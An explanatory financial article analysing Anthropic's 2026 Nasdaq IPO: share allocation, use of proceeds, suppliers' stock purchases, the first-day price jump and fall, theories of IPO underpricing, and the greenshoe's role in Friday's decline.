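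Banks do not normally publish a list of who received shares and how many. Large American fund managers must disclose by mid-February 2027 the shares they held at the end of December. Those disclosures will show more of the owners, but not any fund that bought at $83 and sold in the first weeks.

### How individual investors took part

In late October, Anthropic was considering reserving 15% to 20% of the offering for retail investors (individuals investing their own money), according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026). Dina added that SpaceX had set aside about 20%, after first planning 30%. At the time of the listing, Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) gave the figure as "up to 20%". Retail investors reportedly received about 15%, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That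 is $12.2 billion of the basic offering, or $14 billion including the greenshoe if the same percentage applies to it. Institutions would then have bought the other 85%, worth $69 billion to $79 billion.

Individuals applied through brokers and banks. In the United States, where JPMorgan led the retail offering, customers usually tell a participating broker how many shares they want before the company sets its price. They confirm the order once the price is known, and may then receive all, some or none of the shares. Anyone who missed out had to buy on the exchange, where the first trade was at $111.50.

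Citigroup coordinated the offering to individuals abroad, and Anthropic published a list of the firms taking part, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*. The firms included large banks and the trading apps Revolut, Trade Republic and eToro in nine European Economic Area countries and Switzerland. The platform RetailBook ran the British offering, with brokers such as Hargreaves Lansdown and AJ Bell. Japanese buyers could apply through Rakuten and SBI, among others, and Anthropic also listed firms in Australia and Canada.

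Giving individuals access to shares is popular, and it can also help the seller get a higher price. "Individual money is less sensitive to price," said Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, who argued that banks can charge more when they rely on it. An individual who wants to own part of a famous company is less likely than a fund manager to set a limit based on forecasts of its profits. It is hard to tell how much this mattered for Anthropic. Very large orders from institutions already covered the shares on offer several times over, so the banks probably did not need individual buyers to reach $83.

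### Where the money went

The table multiplies each group of shares by the offer price, using the share counts that Anthropic announced when the deals closed.

| Shares sold | Number | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the basic offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the basic offering | 23.6 million | $1.96 billion | The seven co-founders |
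| Greenshoe | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440.3 million | $119.5 billion | Anthropic $117.6 billion, co-founders $1.96 billion |

Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees. The underwriters kept about 56 cents a share, or 0.7% of the price, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Companies commonly pay around 7% in small American IPOs, but this offering was so large that the fees still came to about $630 million. The banks earned nothing on the private placement.

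The co-founders were the only existing holders who sold in the offering. Before the pricing, the press put their sale at $1.75 billion, the value of the same shares at the midpoint of the price range. The final amount averages about $280 million per co-founder. Dina gave no reason for the sale. Founders often sell a little at an IPO to pay taxes or because nearly all their wealth is in one company. Anthropic's co-founders supplied 2.4% of the shares in the basic offering, so the sale is weak evidence about how they see the company's prospects.

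Oreskovic reported that Anthropic plans to spend heavily on computing infrastructure to train its models. Amodei told investors that compute was "the deepest business dilemma". Shortly before the pricing, 송 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 현금 2,127억 달러 확보해도 2030년까지 컴퓨팅 대금 절반 못 채운다*, calculated that Anthropic would have $212.7 billion of cash after the listing, less than half of its computing bills through 2030. With the larger offering, the final proceeds plus the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September come to about $249 billion, or 55% of those bills. Anthropic will have to get the rest from customers, lenders or further share sales.

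### Why suppliers bought $26 billion of stock

Cape Fear Advisors listed what each of the seven buyers in the private placement bought and how it is connected to Anthropic.

| Buyer | Amount | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Supplies cloud capacity and chips |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Supplies chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Supplies chips under an agreement made in July |
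| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leases chips to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Supplies cloud capacity |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | Makes the fast memory that AI chips need |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Manufactures AI chips |

These purchases are weak evidence of whether $83 was a good price, because each company had agreed to invest a fixed dollar amount at whatever price was set in the public offering. Together they got 38 million fewer shares at $83 than they would have at $74.

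Most of the money also appears to have come from earlier agreements. Google used an option from a financing deal it had made with Anthropic earlier in the year, which raised its stake to 13.4%. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock when it agreed to supply hardware. Nvidia had disclosed in 2025 that it might invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors inferred that its purchase fulfilled that agreement. In September, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that the chipmaker was considering a purchase of this size. If the inference about Nvidia is right, $22.5 billion of the $26 billion came from earlier deals.

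Critics object that suppliers are paying their own customer to buy from them. Gibson reported that Nigel Green, head of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, argued that the AI boom is being "financed in a loop" and that Anthropic's listing would pass the risk to ordinary investors. 송 also described how the suppliers' investment can return to them as payment for chips.

Suppose Nvidia pays Anthropic $10 billion for shares and Anthropic spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back, so it has in effect traded chips for a stake in Anthropic. But its accounts show $10 billion of sales, which investors may take as evidence of demand for AI. If Anthropic later ran into trouble, Nvidia would lose a customer and much of its investment at the same time. Something similar happened to makers of telephone equipment around 2001, when young telecoms companies that had borrowed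 from them to buy equipment went bankrupt.

The best answer to this criticism is that the placement was small compared with Anthropic's revenue and what it owes its suppliers. Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and at that pace it would take in more in five months than the seven companies invested. Google's purchase equals about 8% of the minimum that Anthropic owes it for cloud services, and Microsoft's equals about 2%. Broadcom's equals less than 1% of the rent on its chips. Suppliers also have an ordinary reason to own shares in a fast-growing customer, because they gain if it succeeds. Public investors put in three and a half times as much money as the suppliers did, at the same price.

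This answer is weaker in the short term, because the $26 billion placement equals more than a third of the compute commitments that fall due in the twelve months from October. The $26 billion also excludes the other financing that Broadcom, Amazon and Google have promised, which comes to as much as $67 billion after Google's share purchase. Together they make up to $93 billion, or about a tenth of all Anthropic's compute commitments. So suppliers are financing a real but limited part of what Anthropic buys, more through credit than by buying shares in the placement.

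Outside investors could judge Anthropic's dealings with its partners more easily if both sides disclosed them. In November Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen supply, investment and hosting relationships. Each side named the other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Nvidia's filings for the year did not name Anthropic, so shareholders could not tell from them how much of Nvidia's sales depended on a company it was about to help finance.

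## Why did the shares open 34% higher and close 17% higher on Thursday?

Investors had ordered about six times as many shares at $83 as the banks sold them. Those who wanted more had to buy on Nasdaq on Thursday 19 November, when most of Anthropic's existing shareholders could not yet sell. The opening auction matched the first rush of orders at $111.50 and used up most of the demand at that price. Within half an hour the shares had lost half of their gain. They closed near that level, at $97.17, although the rest of the market was falling.

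### Before the first trade

Dario and Daniela Amodei rang Nasdaq's opening bell that morning, but trading in Anthropic's shares didn't start until more than two hours later. The market rose at first, with the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the exchange, up 1.5% just after 9:30 a.m., according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

Two unofficial markets had already given a rough idea of the price. Grey markets, where dealers quote prices for shares that have not yet listed, had implied a 27% gain, to about $105. Later, perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let traders bet on a share without owning it, implied a 25% gain, to about $104. The few analysts who had started covering the company were more optimistic. Five recommended buying, with an average price target of about $116, and the one at the investment bank Needham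 set a target of $150.

### How the opening auction found one price

In its opening auction, Nasdaq picks the price at which the most shares would trade. While orders come in, it publishes a running estimate of that price and of how many orders would go unfilled, and traders add, change or cancel orders in response. Trading begins once the estimate has settled and an underwriter tells Nasdaq that the stock is ready.

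The table gives an invented example, in millions of shares. Each row includes everyone who would accept that price, so as the price rises, buyers want fewer shares and sellers offer more.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares on sale | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | 170 | 90 | 90 |
| $110 | 140 | 130 | 130 |
| $115 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| $120 | 60 | 190 | 60 |

The auction price here is $110, so a buyer who offered $120 and a seller who would have accepted $105 both trade at that price. Everyone who was willing to pay more than $110 has then bought shares, apart from people who arrive later. Most of the remaining buyers want a lower price, so the shares can fall straight after the auction without any bad news.

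Something like this probably happened to Anthropic. About $15 billion of its shares traded in the first minute, roughly twice as much as in SpaceX's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At $111.50, that is about 135 million shares, or 12% of those sold in the IPO. Most of those 135 million presumably traded in the auction.

### Half the gain gone in half an hour

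Trading began just before noon. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gave a midday price of about $107. A snapshot of Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* shows the shares at $96.00 by 12:17 p.m., with 311.7 million already traded, more than a quarter of the number sold in the IPO. It also shows a high for the day of $115.10, slightly above the $114.99 that CBS News reported.

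| Thursday 19 November, New York time | Share price | Change from $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First trade, just before noon | $111.50 | +34% |
| High, soon afterwards | $115.10 | +39% |
| 12:17 p.m. | $96.00 | +16% |
| Low, in the afternoon | Just under $92.80 | +12% |
| Close, 4 p.m. | $97.17 | +17% |
| After-hours trading | $92.60 | +12% |

Investors who bought at the first trade had lost about 13% by the close, and those who bought at the high had lost almost 16%. A 13% fall on the $15 billion of shares traded in the first minute comes to about $1.9 billion.

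The wider market explains only part of the fall. The Nasdaq Composite was still up more than 1% after Anthropic opened and ended the day down 2.3%, a swing of about 3.5%. Anthropic's shares fell four times as far in their first half hour, then closed slightly above their 12:17 price. Chip stocks were also giving up their morning gains around noon, so the market may have added to the early slide, but it probably did not start it.

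When SpaceX listed in June, its shares opened only 11% above the offer price and closed 19% above it, so even people who bought at the opening had made money by the close. Anthropic's closing gain was almost the same, but its opening price was unusually high.

Commentators were fairly positive that evening. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth Management said the listing might be "the breath of fresh air that the tech trade needed" (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, 2026). Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called it a critical step in reassuring the market, but "really just the beginning" (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Tangermann was less impressed, noting that the company was worth far less than the $2 trillion investors had once expected (*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026).

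### How much did individual investors matter?

Retail investors traded about $772 million of Anthropic shares on Thursday, Reuters reported, the most on any IPO's first day since the data firm Vanda Research began keeping records in 2012. The previous record was SpaceX's $669 million. Online brokerages in Singapore said Anthropic was their most-traded stock that day (Lim, 2026, *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*).

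The $772 million counts purchases and sales together. Before trading began, Vanda expected individuals to buy about $250 million more than they sold, twice the figure for SpaceX, according to 金融界's *Anthropic IPO迎来散户狂热！首日净买入额或达2.5亿美元，创有记录以来最高* (2026). By late afternoon it had cut its estimate to between $50 million and $60 million, according to 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). That was about half of SpaceX's $118 million and less than the $92 million for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2021. Individuals traded Anthropic's shares more than those of any previous debut, but they sold almost as much as they bought.

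Individual investors were also a small part of the market. At least $30 billion worth of shares had traded by 12:17, roughly half an hour after trading began, and Vanda's retail total for the whole day was less than 3% of that. Steven Quirk of Robinhood, a trading app popular with individuals, also said that institutions dominated the first day. Data from the fund company Vanguard showed that most of its clients who pick their own investments stayed out of the IPO, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*.

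People who bought at the peak lost money, but most of that money probably belonged to funds and professional traders. Most early investors could not sell on Thursday, and the co-founders had sold their shares at $83. These facts weaken a popular criticism of the listing. In *Heads they win. Tails you lose*, Blakeley (2026) called it a textbook case of a bubble moving wealth upwards, with early investors selling while prices are high and people who bought at the peak left with losses. The criticism could become more accurate later, when early investors are free to sell.

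### Did the small free float push up the price?

The IPO put only about 8% of Anthropic's outstanding shares on the market. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller described how such scarcity can raise a price. Suppose 100 investors disagree about what a share is worth and each will buy at most one. If there are 80 shares, the price has to be low enough to attract fairly sceptical investors, but if there are only eight, the eight most optimistic investors can buy them all, and the price depends on what they think. Sceptics could push it down by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, but there are usually few shares to borrow on the first day of trading.

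Lock-ups made this effect stronger for Anthropic by preventing many early backers from selling. Many would have been happy to sell some of their shares at $111.50, and their orders would have lowered the auction price.

Anthropic's staff were a partial exception, because they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, Dina reported. EconoTimes put the value of all employee equity at $232.5 billion at the offer price. A tenth of that would be about 280 million shares, a quarter of the number sold in the IPO. The real number was probably far lower, since much of the equity consists of options and awards that employees may not yet have been able to turn into shares. Still, staff sales may have contributed to the fall after the opening.

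The comparison with SpaceX suggests that a small float alone did not cause the jump. SpaceX's IPO, including its greenshoe, came to about 5% of its valuation at the offer price. Anthropic's came to about 6% of its fully diluted valuation, yet its shares opened three times as far above their offer price. Scarcity probably helped Anthropic's shares open high, but it can't explain why their jump was so much larger than SpaceX's. The float also stayed small all day, so scarcity can't explain why the price fell after the open.

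### Why new shares usually rise on their first day

A first-day gain is normal, and Anthropic's 17% was close to the long-run average for American IPOs. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps the standard statistics on them, puts the average since 1980 at about 19%, measured from the offer price to the first day's close. First-day gains averaged about 7% in the 1980s and about 65% in 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom.

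Investors who receive shares at the offer price normally get almost all of this gain. Christopher Barry and Robert Jennings found in 1993 that most of the average first-day rise had happened by the first trade. People who buy once trading starts therefore miss most of it, which is why Callie Cox of the advisory firm Plancorp could warn on Thursday morning that hot IPOs rarely do well at first, even though the average IPO rises by almost a fifth.

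*Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (Kevin Rock, 1986) gives one of the best-known explanations for why companies keep selling shares too cheaply. Some investors know more than others about what a company is worth, and they order shares only when the offer price is too low. Less informed investors order shares in good and bad offerings alike, so they get a small part of what they order in the good ones and all of what they order in the bad ones. Economists call this problem the winner's curse.

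Suppose a less informed investor orders $1,000 of shares in each of two offerings. The first rises 20%, but it is so popular that she receives only $250 of shares and makes $50. The second falls 10%, and because few others want it, she receives the full $1,000 and loses $100. The two offerings gained 5% on average, but she lost $50. She would break even if the first offering rose 40%, which would make the average first-day gain 15%. If companies need money from investors like her, they have to price their shares low enough that these investors keep buying into IPOs.

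Francis Koh and Terry Walter tested this in 1989 in Singapore, where shares in popular offerings were allotted by ballot and the odds of getting them were public. The average first-day gain was 27%, but only about 1% after they adjusted for the chance of receiving shares.

Anthropic's shares were rationed in the same way. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that ordered shares received none, compared with about a third for SpaceX, according to 中财网. But Rock's explanation for the discount fits Anthropic less well. Large, well-informed funds had ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling, so the company did not need to attract less informed buyers. And anyone who read the news during the roadshow knew the offering was popular.

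Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt proposed a different explanation in 1989, that underpricing pays investors for information. Suppose a fund's research suggests that Anthropic is worth $100 a share, when the range is $70 to $78. If the fund tells the banks and they raise the price to $100, it gains nothing, so it would do better to keep quiet. If they raise the price to only $83 and sell the fund 10 million shares, it can expect to make $170 million. On this view, banks raise the price only part of the way when they hear good news, and sell more shares to investors who shared information with them.

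Kathleen Weiss Hanley found the predicted pattern in a 1993 study of 1,430 American IPOs from the 1980s. Shares priced above their original range rose an average of 20.7% on the first day, compared with 10% for those priced within it and 0.6% for those priced below it. The gap is wider in Ritter's more recent figures. Since 2001, shares priced above their range have risen an average of roughly 35% to 40% on the first day.

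The direction of Anthropic's price changes fits this pattern. The banks set the offer price $9 above the $74 midpoint of the range, and the shares closed another $14.17 higher on the first day, so the banks had made about 40% of the total adjustment before trading began. Measured against Friday's close, they had made 60%. But a 17% gain is small for an offering priced above its range, and only the 34% gain at the open came close to the recent average.

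It is also unclear how much private information the banks needed to buy from investors. Reports of the order totals came out almost daily, and many orders were padded. The banks reportedly favoured existing backers, who may have known a great deal about Anthropic but would probably have bought anyway. If the bankers chose a low range to create momentum, part of the later price rise was planned and did not reflect new information about the company. So Benveniste and Spindt's account probably explains some of Thursday's gain, and deliberately cautious pricing in a weak market explains some of the rest.

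### Did Anthropic leave $13.9 billion on the table?

"Money left on the table" is the extra amount a company would have raised by selling its shares at the first day's closing price. For Anthropic the difference was $14.17 a share, or about $13.9 billion across the 980 million shares in the basic offering. Anthropic would have received $13.55 billion of that, and the seven co-founders about $335 million.

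*Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports Ritter's higher figure of roughly $20 billion, the most ever. That matches the total if the greenshoe and the private placement are included.

| Shares counted | At Thursday's close | At Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offering (980 million) | $13.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| With the greenshoe (1,127 million) | $16.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
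| With the private placement too (1,440 million) | $20.4 billion | $8.5 billion |

Including the private placement is reasonable, because the suppliers had agreed to invest fixed sums and would have received fewer shares at a higher price. It somewhat overstates their gain, since they can't yet sell freely. The record also depends on including the placement. Without it, Anthropic's figure is $13.9 billion, slightly less than the roughly $14.3 billion from a 19% gain on SpaceX's $75 billion basic offering. SpaceX stays level or slightly ahead when both companies' greenshoes are included.

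This was arguably a real cost, because Anthropic needs cash for its compute commitments, and $13.55 billion would have covered nearly ten weeks of the payments due in the next twelve months. In a study of why companies tolerate underpricing, Tim Loughran and Ritter (2002) found that American companies in the 1990s left about twice as much on the table as they paid their banks. Anthropic left about 25 times what it paid, partly because its fees were so low.

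The banks' incentives also differed slightly from Anthropic's. At a fee of 0.7%, they would have earned only about $95 million more by pricing the basic offering at $97.17, while the $83 price gave their investing clients a paper gain of $13.9 billion by Thursday evening.

The cost to existing shareholders was modest, though. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic could have raised the same money in the basic offering by selling about 140 million fewer shares, or 1% of the company. Loughran and Ritter argued that founders rarely complain about underpricing because they learn at the same time that their remaining shares are worth more than they had thought.

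Anthropic also could not have known on Wednesday that it could sell the shares at $97.17, and it may not have been able to. Thursday's price came from trading in a limited number of shares among people eager to own them. To sell all 980 million at that price, Anthropic would have had to find buyers for every share before trading began, including buyers who were counting on a discount.

Facebook did the opposite in 2012, raising both the price and the size of its offering shortly before listing. Its shares closed the first day up only 0.6%, so it had sold them for almost their market price, but within four months they had lost more than half their value. A low offer price also gives some legal protection. American law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, but it counts only losses below the offer price, so people who bought at $111.50 can't claim for the fall to $83.

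Pricing the offering cautiously looked less costly after the shares fell on Friday. The money left on the table in the basic offering had shrunk to $5.8 billion by Friday's close, and at the day's low of $83.05 it was only $49 million. If Anthropic had sold its shares at $97.17, investors in the offering would have been down 8.5% after two days. The company may need to ask many of them for money again before 2030.

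## Why did the shares fall on Friday?

Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on Friday 20 November, to $88.91, mainly because investors around the world were selling AI stocks. The sell-off had begun weeks before Anthropic listed. But Anthropic's shares fell much further than those of most other AI companies in the morning, then recovered part of the loss while the others kept falling, so something else was probably affecting the price too. Some investors blamed the banks for giving up one way of supporting the shares and for leaving many funds without any shares, but the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the sell-off.

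### Down 15%, then a partial recovery

The shares had slipped to about $92.60 in after-hours trading on Thursday. Early on Friday they were at about $91, as Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*. By 7:25 a.m. in New York they were down more than 10%, to below $87.50, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

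From the market's opening until early afternoon, news reports gave prices between about $84.70 and $87.30. The lowest price in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026), published at 1:30 p.m., was $84.74, so the shares probably reached the day's low of $83.05 later. That low was almost 15% below Thursday's close and 28% below Thursday's high. The shares then rose 7% before the close.

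Anthropic's market value fell by about $109 billion that day, according to Driebusch, Clark and colleagues (2026) in *The Blame Game Has Begun Over Anthropic's Turbulent Trading Debut*, an article in The Wall Street Journal. That figure counts only the shares outstanding. Counting all of the roughly 18 billion fully diluted shares, the loss was about $149 billion. Several outlets, including the Associated Press and The New York Times, reported a fall of 9.1%, which matches the early closing figure of $88.30, instead of 8.5%.

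*Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) compares the results for two investors with 100 shares each. The one who received shares at the offer price was still $591 ahead on Friday evening, before fees and taxes, while the one who bought at Thursday's first trade had lost $2,259. Almost two-thirds of that loss came on Thursday, even though headlines reported a 17% gain that day.

### What had worried investors since October

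The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, reached a record on 6 October. By Friday's close it had fallen more than 10% from that peak, a drop investors call a correction. It had also fallen for seven trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). Singh pointed out that the streak began the week before Anthropic's shares started trading.

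The first worry was the return on AI spending. Randall reported that the investment firm Morningstar estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had committed about $750 billion to capital spending in 2026, and that AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had together earned about $100 billion in revenue. If the equipment lasted five years, it would have to earn $150 billion a year to cover its purchase price, before electricity and staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because cloud companies also rent computing to many other customers and use it for their own products. Even so, AI revenue would have to grow several times to justify the spending, which Morningstar expected to approach $1 trillion in 2027.

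Rennison (2026) wrote in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* that companies were also borrowing much of the money and that the cloud companies' borrowing costs were rising. Higher interest rates hurt AI stocks because they make each new data centre more expensive to finance and reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now at an interest rate of 4%, but about $56 at 6%. Investors were valuing Anthropic mostly on distant profits, so its shares should be sensitive to rates.

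In November the worries spread to Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. Jensen Huang, who had run the company for 33 years, resigned after reports about his personal conduct. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Wired report that board members had also become frustrated with his "lack of candor". Elon Musk added to the alarm by writing that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Huang rather than written contracts.

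This mattered beyond Nvidia because investors had come to see the company as a backstop for the whole industry, Dina reported. Nvidia invests in its customers, and had just put $10 billion into Anthropic, so a weaker Nvidia could mean less money for companies that need to build. The first shock was limited, though. Technology stocks fell on Friday 13 November, but the main indexes still ended the week higher, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up*.

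Investors also expected new data centres to have more trouble getting permits after the midterm elections, because Democrats won heavily and some candidates had campaigned to slow construction. That would affect Anthropic directly, because some of its compute contracts depend on regulatory approval and a shortage of capacity would limit how much it could sell.

Only one of the reported worries, Apple's plans for its own AI agent, was about competition with Anthropic. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user. Bloomberg linked Apple's plans to the fall in after-hours trading on Thursday. Apple controls the software on more than a billion phones, so it could put an agent in front of consumers more easily than Anthropic can. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and programmers who pay by usage, and an Apple agent would not obviously take those customers away. Randall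 concluded that no news specific to Anthropic caused Friday's early losses. Apple's plans explain at most the after-hours fall of $4.57, a little over half of the total, and the wider market was also weak that evening.

By Friday some investors seemed to be selling because others were. The bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). Gold fell by more than 4%. Investors often buy gold when they are frightened, so its fall suggests that some were selling whatever they could to raise cash. Many did move money into US government bonds.

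### How much of the fall can the market explain?

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% on Friday. If Anthropic's shares had fallen by the same percentage, they would have closed at about $92.00, so the index accounts for about 62% of the actual fall. But shares in fast-growing technology companies usually move more than the index. If Anthropic's normally move 1.6 times as much, the market's decline explains the whole fall. That ratio would not be unusual, but two days of trading are too few to measure it.

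Other AI companies did worse. Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* that Nvidia closed down 14%, its steepest one-day fall since January 2025. AMD, a rival chipmaker, lost about 13%. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with a very large stake in OpenAI, fell 14.5% in Tokyo. It is perhaps the closest thing to a listed AI developer other than Anthropic. The Tokyo market had closed before New York opened, so SoftBank's investors were partly reacting to Thursday's losses in America.

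Nvidia and AMD also had bad news of their own, which makes them poor measures of the general mood. Reuters reported on Friday that SEC staff were examining potential accounting issues at Nvidia, though it noted that many such investigations end without action. California had also subpoenaed the company in an inquiry into whether advanced chips had reached China. On Thursday the short-seller Hunterbrook had alleged that AMD firmware had turned up in companies on a US blacklist. AMD told CNBC that it complies with US law.

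Prices during the day complicate the explanation that the shares fell because the wider market did. The table uses figures from Reuters, Randall, Dina and EconoTimes, taken at slightly different times.

| | Before the opening | Late morning to early afternoon | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −6% to −10% | −10% to −13% | −8.5% |
| Nvidia | −2.7% | −6% to −7% | −14% |
| AMD | −5.4% | −8% | −13% |
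| Nasdaq Composite | −1.8% (Nasdaq 100 futures) | −2.9% to −3.5% | −5.3% |

At midday, Reuters also reported that the chip designer Marvell was down more than 8% and SpaceX more than 6%. Anthropic was down about 10%, more than any of them, but by the close it had done much better than Nvidia and AMD.

In the early afternoon, Anthropic was down 12.8% at roughly the time the Nasdaq Composite was down 3.45%. Even a fall 1.6 times as large as the index's would have been only about 5.5%, so about seven percentage points, or $7 a share, had some other cause. That gap had disappeared by the close. The market's fall alone therefore roughly explains the final result, but it doesn't explain the extra fall or the recovery.

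Some of the extra fall was probably the usual volatility of a new share. People who had bought at $111.50 were already losing money and may have sold to limit their losses. "A decline in share value is normal following a high-profile listing," said Tejal Patel of the SOC Investment Group, quoted by Reuters. Nvidia's troubles do not seem to have been the main influence on Anthropic's shares. On Monday, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares jumped 30%, while Anthropic's barely moved, according to Dina.

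Anthropic may also have made the market's fall slightly worse. Investors had hoped that a strong debut would revive AI stocks, and they were disappointed. They also had to pay for $93.5 billion of IPO shares when the offering closed on Friday, and some may have sold other technology stocks to do so. But the payment can't account for much of the fall, which had begun before anyone owed the money. Nvidia alone lost about $900 billion of market value that week, according to Phillips (2026) in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*.

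### How a greenshoe can support a share price

The fall also drew attention to the greenshoe, which the banks had used in full before trading opened on Friday.

The banks had sold investors 147 million extra shares for $12.2 billion and still owed those shares, which traders call a short position. Under the prospectus, they had 30 days to close it by buying new shares from Anthropic or existing ones on the market, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) explained. Morgan Stanley handled any such purchases for the group.

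The choice depends on the share price. The table shows what the banks would have gained or lost by buying all 147 million shares on the market, compared with the $12.2 billion they had already collected. It excludes trading costs and any price rise caused by their own buying.

| Market price | Cost of 147 million shares | Banks' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $97.17, Thursday's close | $14.28 billion | −$2.08 billion |
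| $88.91, Friday's close | $13.07 billion | −$0.87 billion |
| $83.00, offer price | $12.20 billion | None |
| $75.00, for illustration | $11.03 billion | +$1.18 billion |

The arrangement gives banks a financial reason to support a share's price only when it falls below the offer price. The company then raises less money, because it doesn't sell the extra shares.

Banks often buy shares on the market after an IPO to close a short position. In a study published in 2000, the finance professor Reena Aggarwal found that they did so in more than half of the American IPOs she examined. On average they bought about 11% of the offering over about 17 days.

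Using the option at once is also normal when a share has risen. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on Thursday, and the banks had to deliver 1.127 billion shares to investors on Friday. Without the option they would have had only 980 million and would probably have had to borrow the rest.

### Did the banks use the option too early?

Dina later reported that a former head of capital markets at Bank of America called the early exercise "somewhat opportunistic". The banks could have kept the option for up to 30 days. Waiting carried little risk, because they could still have bought the shares from Anthropic at $83. If the price had dropped to $75, they could have made more than $1 billion while supporting the price. They gave up that possibility during the worst week for the S&P 500 since April 2025.

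If the banks were being opportunistic, fees were not the reason. In most IPOs the banks earn their usual fee on greenshoe shares too, which gives them a reason to use the option. Anthropic had negotiated to pay nothing on them, according to Jay Ritter, whom Wang and Vinn (2026) interviewed for *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*. At the 56 cents a share that the banks earned on the basic offering, a fee on the greenshoe shares would have added $82 million to the roughly $550 million they made.

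Anthropic gained the most from the early exercise. It received another $12.2 billion on Friday, some or all of which it might not have received if the banks had waited and the shares had fallen below $83. The banks also benefited, because they closed a very large short position and no longer had to manage it.

Existing shareholders bore the cost. Carsten Hesse, who follows index events at the bank Berenberg, said investors were "losing an important potential source of buying support". Reuters also reported that Morgan Stanley had closed the position meant to stabilise the price.

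However, the support would not have helped at Friday's prices. Buying shares to stop their price from falling would normally count as market manipulation, and American rules allow it around an offering only under strict conditions. Under Rule 104 of the SEC's Regulation M, banks may not bid above the offer price to stabilise the shares. Anthropic's shares never traded below $83.05 that day, so nobody would have sold to a bank bidding the offer price of $83 or less.

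A different part of the rules covers buying shares to close a short position, and it sets no maximum price. The banks could therefore have bought at $90, but they had no reason to, because it would have cost them $7 a share more than buying from Anthropic, or about $1 billion in all.

The loss of support could still have affected the price by changing what investors expected. Somebody who buys at $87 takes less risk if a bank is likely to buy 147 million shares once the price drops below $83. Without the bank as a likely buyer, $87 looks a little less attractive. Early on Friday, the shares' loss grew from about 6% to more than 10% around the time the news came out, which is consistent with this. But the market was also falling then, and trading before the opening is usually thin.

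The lost support was also small compared with the trading. More than 311 million shares had changed hands in the first half hour on Thursday, over twice as many as the banks would have needed to buy. Such support may also achieve little. When Facebook listed in 2012, its banks bought heavily on the first day to keep the shares at the $38 offer price, but the shares closed 10% below it on the second day. Phillips also made the comparison with Facebook. SpaceX's banks used their greenshoe too, and its shares rose from about $161 at their first close in June to a peak of $201.80 two trading days later. Because SpaceX's shares were rising and did not need support, this comparison shows only that using a greenshoe does not by itself make a share fall.

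The greenshoe therefore explains little, or perhaps none, of Friday's fall. It would have mattered more if the shares had fallen below $83.

### Funds that received no shares

Driebusch and colleagues reported that investors and others blamed the fall on "angry fund managers shut out of the offering", among other things. More than half of the institutions that placed orders reportedly got no shares.

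The complaint makes some sense given how funds usually build a position. A fund that receives a third of the shares it wants often buys more in the first days, since the low price it paid for that third keeps its average cost down. A fund that received nothing has to pay the market price for every share, so it may be less willing to buy. However, the exclusion could also have pushed the price up, because funds that wanted Anthropic shares and received none could buy them only on the exchange.

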